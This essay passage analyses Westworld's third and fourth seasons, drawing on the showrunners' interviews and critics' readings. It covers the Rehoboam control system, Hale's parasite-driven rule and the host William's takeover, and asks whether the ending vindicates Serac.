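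He is most alarmed that people hand difficult decisions to an algorithm and then deny that anyone is responsible. He sees the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which automated software forced planes down while the pilots fought it, as an apt metaphor for the moment. Serac's earpiece fits this worry better than anything else in the season. Caleb's job applications fit it too, since each employer can say that it only followed the file. The outlier programme fits it less well, because somebody decided to freeze those people and is proud of it.

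The makers were blunter after the finale. Denise Thé, who wrote the episode with Nolan, told TheWrap that Dolores had fought for her freedom and wanted the human world, but found "humans being enslaved" when she reached it. Thé compared her to a child who rails against her parents and grows up to look after them. Nolan described Dolores as forgiving humanity and trying to free it.

"Enslaved" is a stronger word than "cage", so there is little doubt about what Thé and Nolan think of the order. Neither says in these interviews that the projection is false. Nolan also says he likes viewers not to know whether Dolores is the hero or the villain, a question Ford asked her in season 1 and the writers kept asking in the next two seasons. Thé and Nolan seem to have meant the order to be a cage and to have left open what would be lost by breaking it.

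### What critics made of it

Faucheux is the most sympathetic to Dolores, whom she calls a revolutionary hero. In her reading, hosts and humans are victims of the same kind of system, which takes away their power to choose while giving them an illusion of freedom (the Wild West for park visitors, meritocracy for everyone outside). She calls Rehoboam a eugenic system for controlling the population and getting the most labour out of it.

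"Eugenic" is fair, since the machine decides who may have children. The part about labour is less convincing, because keeping a capable man like Caleb on a building site wastes his ability, and Serac never mentions output. He wants people to be predictable, even when that makes them less productive. Faucheux also says that Dolores might "save humans from themselves", which is how Serac would describe his own work. Dolores and Serac differ over what people need saving from and whether to tell them.

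She is much harder on Serac, whose scheme she finds "cartoonish at best". She can't believe in him as a fully human character. David Sims made a related criticism in The Atlantic, arguing that big data makes a poor villain. A database has no face or grudge, which is a problem for a thriller and may explain why the writers gave the machine a human spokesman. But a villain with a grudge would have made the order easier to condemn and less interesting, because viewers could have blamed everything on him.

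Sebastián-Martín takes the show's social criticism seriously but doubts how far it goes. He reads the "social peace" that Rehoboam keeps as the preservation of existing hierarchies, and says the technology reinforces divisions of class and gender, as he thinks technology does in reality. But he finds that the series repeatedly raises hopes of a better world and then crushes them by restoring the old conflicts or making them worse. Writing before season 4, he feared that viewers would be stuck in a "loop of anti-utopian cynicism".

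The season's writers avoid the question of whether Rehoboam only preserves the old hierarchies. Liam Jr. inherits his position, and poor men like Caleb stay poor, which supports Sebastián-Martín's view. But Rehoboam is supposed to reward potential regardless of background. Nussbaum remarks that the writers never ask whether its system is any less fair than one in which success depends on having rich parents or on skin colour. For a clever child from a poor family, Rehoboam might be an improvement on the world we have, and she might reasonably care more about getting into university than about being controlled.

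### Season four: another order, without the excuse

The fourth season, broadcast by HBO in 2022, begins seven years after Rehoboam's end. Caleb has a wife and a daughter and has gone back to construction work. For a short time, life without the machine seems fairly ordinary, which is mildly encouraging for those who wanted it gone.

The Hale copy spreads a parasite, carried by flies, that makes people obey signals from a tower. Twenty-three years later she rules nearly all of humanity. The A.V. Club's *Westworld peeks behind the curtain of its gamified reality* describes the result as a world of human playthings. Hale makes a crowd dance in the street on a whim, and three women form a chair for her. Christina, a writer played by the same actress as Dolores, creates stories that people in the city unknowingly live out. She is horrified when she finds out, and eventually learns that the city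 is real but she isn't physically in it.

There are outliers here too, people who stop responding to the control, notice the tower and realise that someone else has been writing their lives. Hale sends a host copy of William to hunt them, while a group of rebels tries to reach them first. A woman he is hunting makes him question his own reality.

By the definition of a cage, Hale's city is a more complete version of Serac's order. Her motive is different, because she despises humans and isn't protecting them from anything. Anyone who thinks Serac's order was acceptable because he meant well has to explain what would have stopped a later owner from having different intentions.

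Hale isn't even good for her own kind. She wants the hosts to give up their human-looking bodies and become something greater, but many of them would rather stay in the city or die. The A.V. Club's *Westworld goes back to where it all began (again)* says she has built a world in her own image that most others don't find tempting. The review covers the seventh episode, in which the host William visits the human William, whom Hale has kept prisoner for decades. The old man tells him that culture doesn't survive and only cockroaches do. The host kills him, shoots Hale and takes over her system, which he uses to make humans and hosts kill each other.

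Nobody can undo the damage. The SFRA Review compares the ending to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers also wipe out their makers and then face extinction themselves. Dolores has recovered her memory and passes into the Sublime, where she may be able to save the last form of conscious life. HBO cancelled the show before a fifth season could reveal whether she does.

### Does it prove Serac right?

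Serac said that humanity would die out without his machine. Rehoboam is gone, and about thirty years later humanity is dying out.

The projection doesn't match what happens, though, since the end comes about twenty years before even its earliest date. More importantly, it described people destroying themselves once nobody steered them. In season 4 somebody is steering nearly everyone, and a host orders their destruction, so it would be odd to count that as evidence of what free people do.

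Serac took most of season 3 to identify Hale, even though she ran Delos, which weakens any claim that Rehoboam would have caught her if it had still been running. He did treat the hosts as a threat, and he set about getting rid of them after taking over Delos. But he also helped create the enemy who made extinction possible, while claiming to prevent it. The SFRA Review notes that the loss of her family radicalised Hale, and Serac had them killed with a car bomb. Before that, she had been a host who was learning to love a human child.

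The ruin also depends on the kind of power that Serac thought humanity needed. Because one system already controls billions of people, the host William can take it over without having to defeat them, just as Dolores took over Incite's system with Liam's key and Caleb took over Rehoboam. Neither of humanity's two controllers in season 4 is harmless. Even if each new controller of such a system had a 90% chance of being harmless, the chance that seven in a row would be harmless is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.
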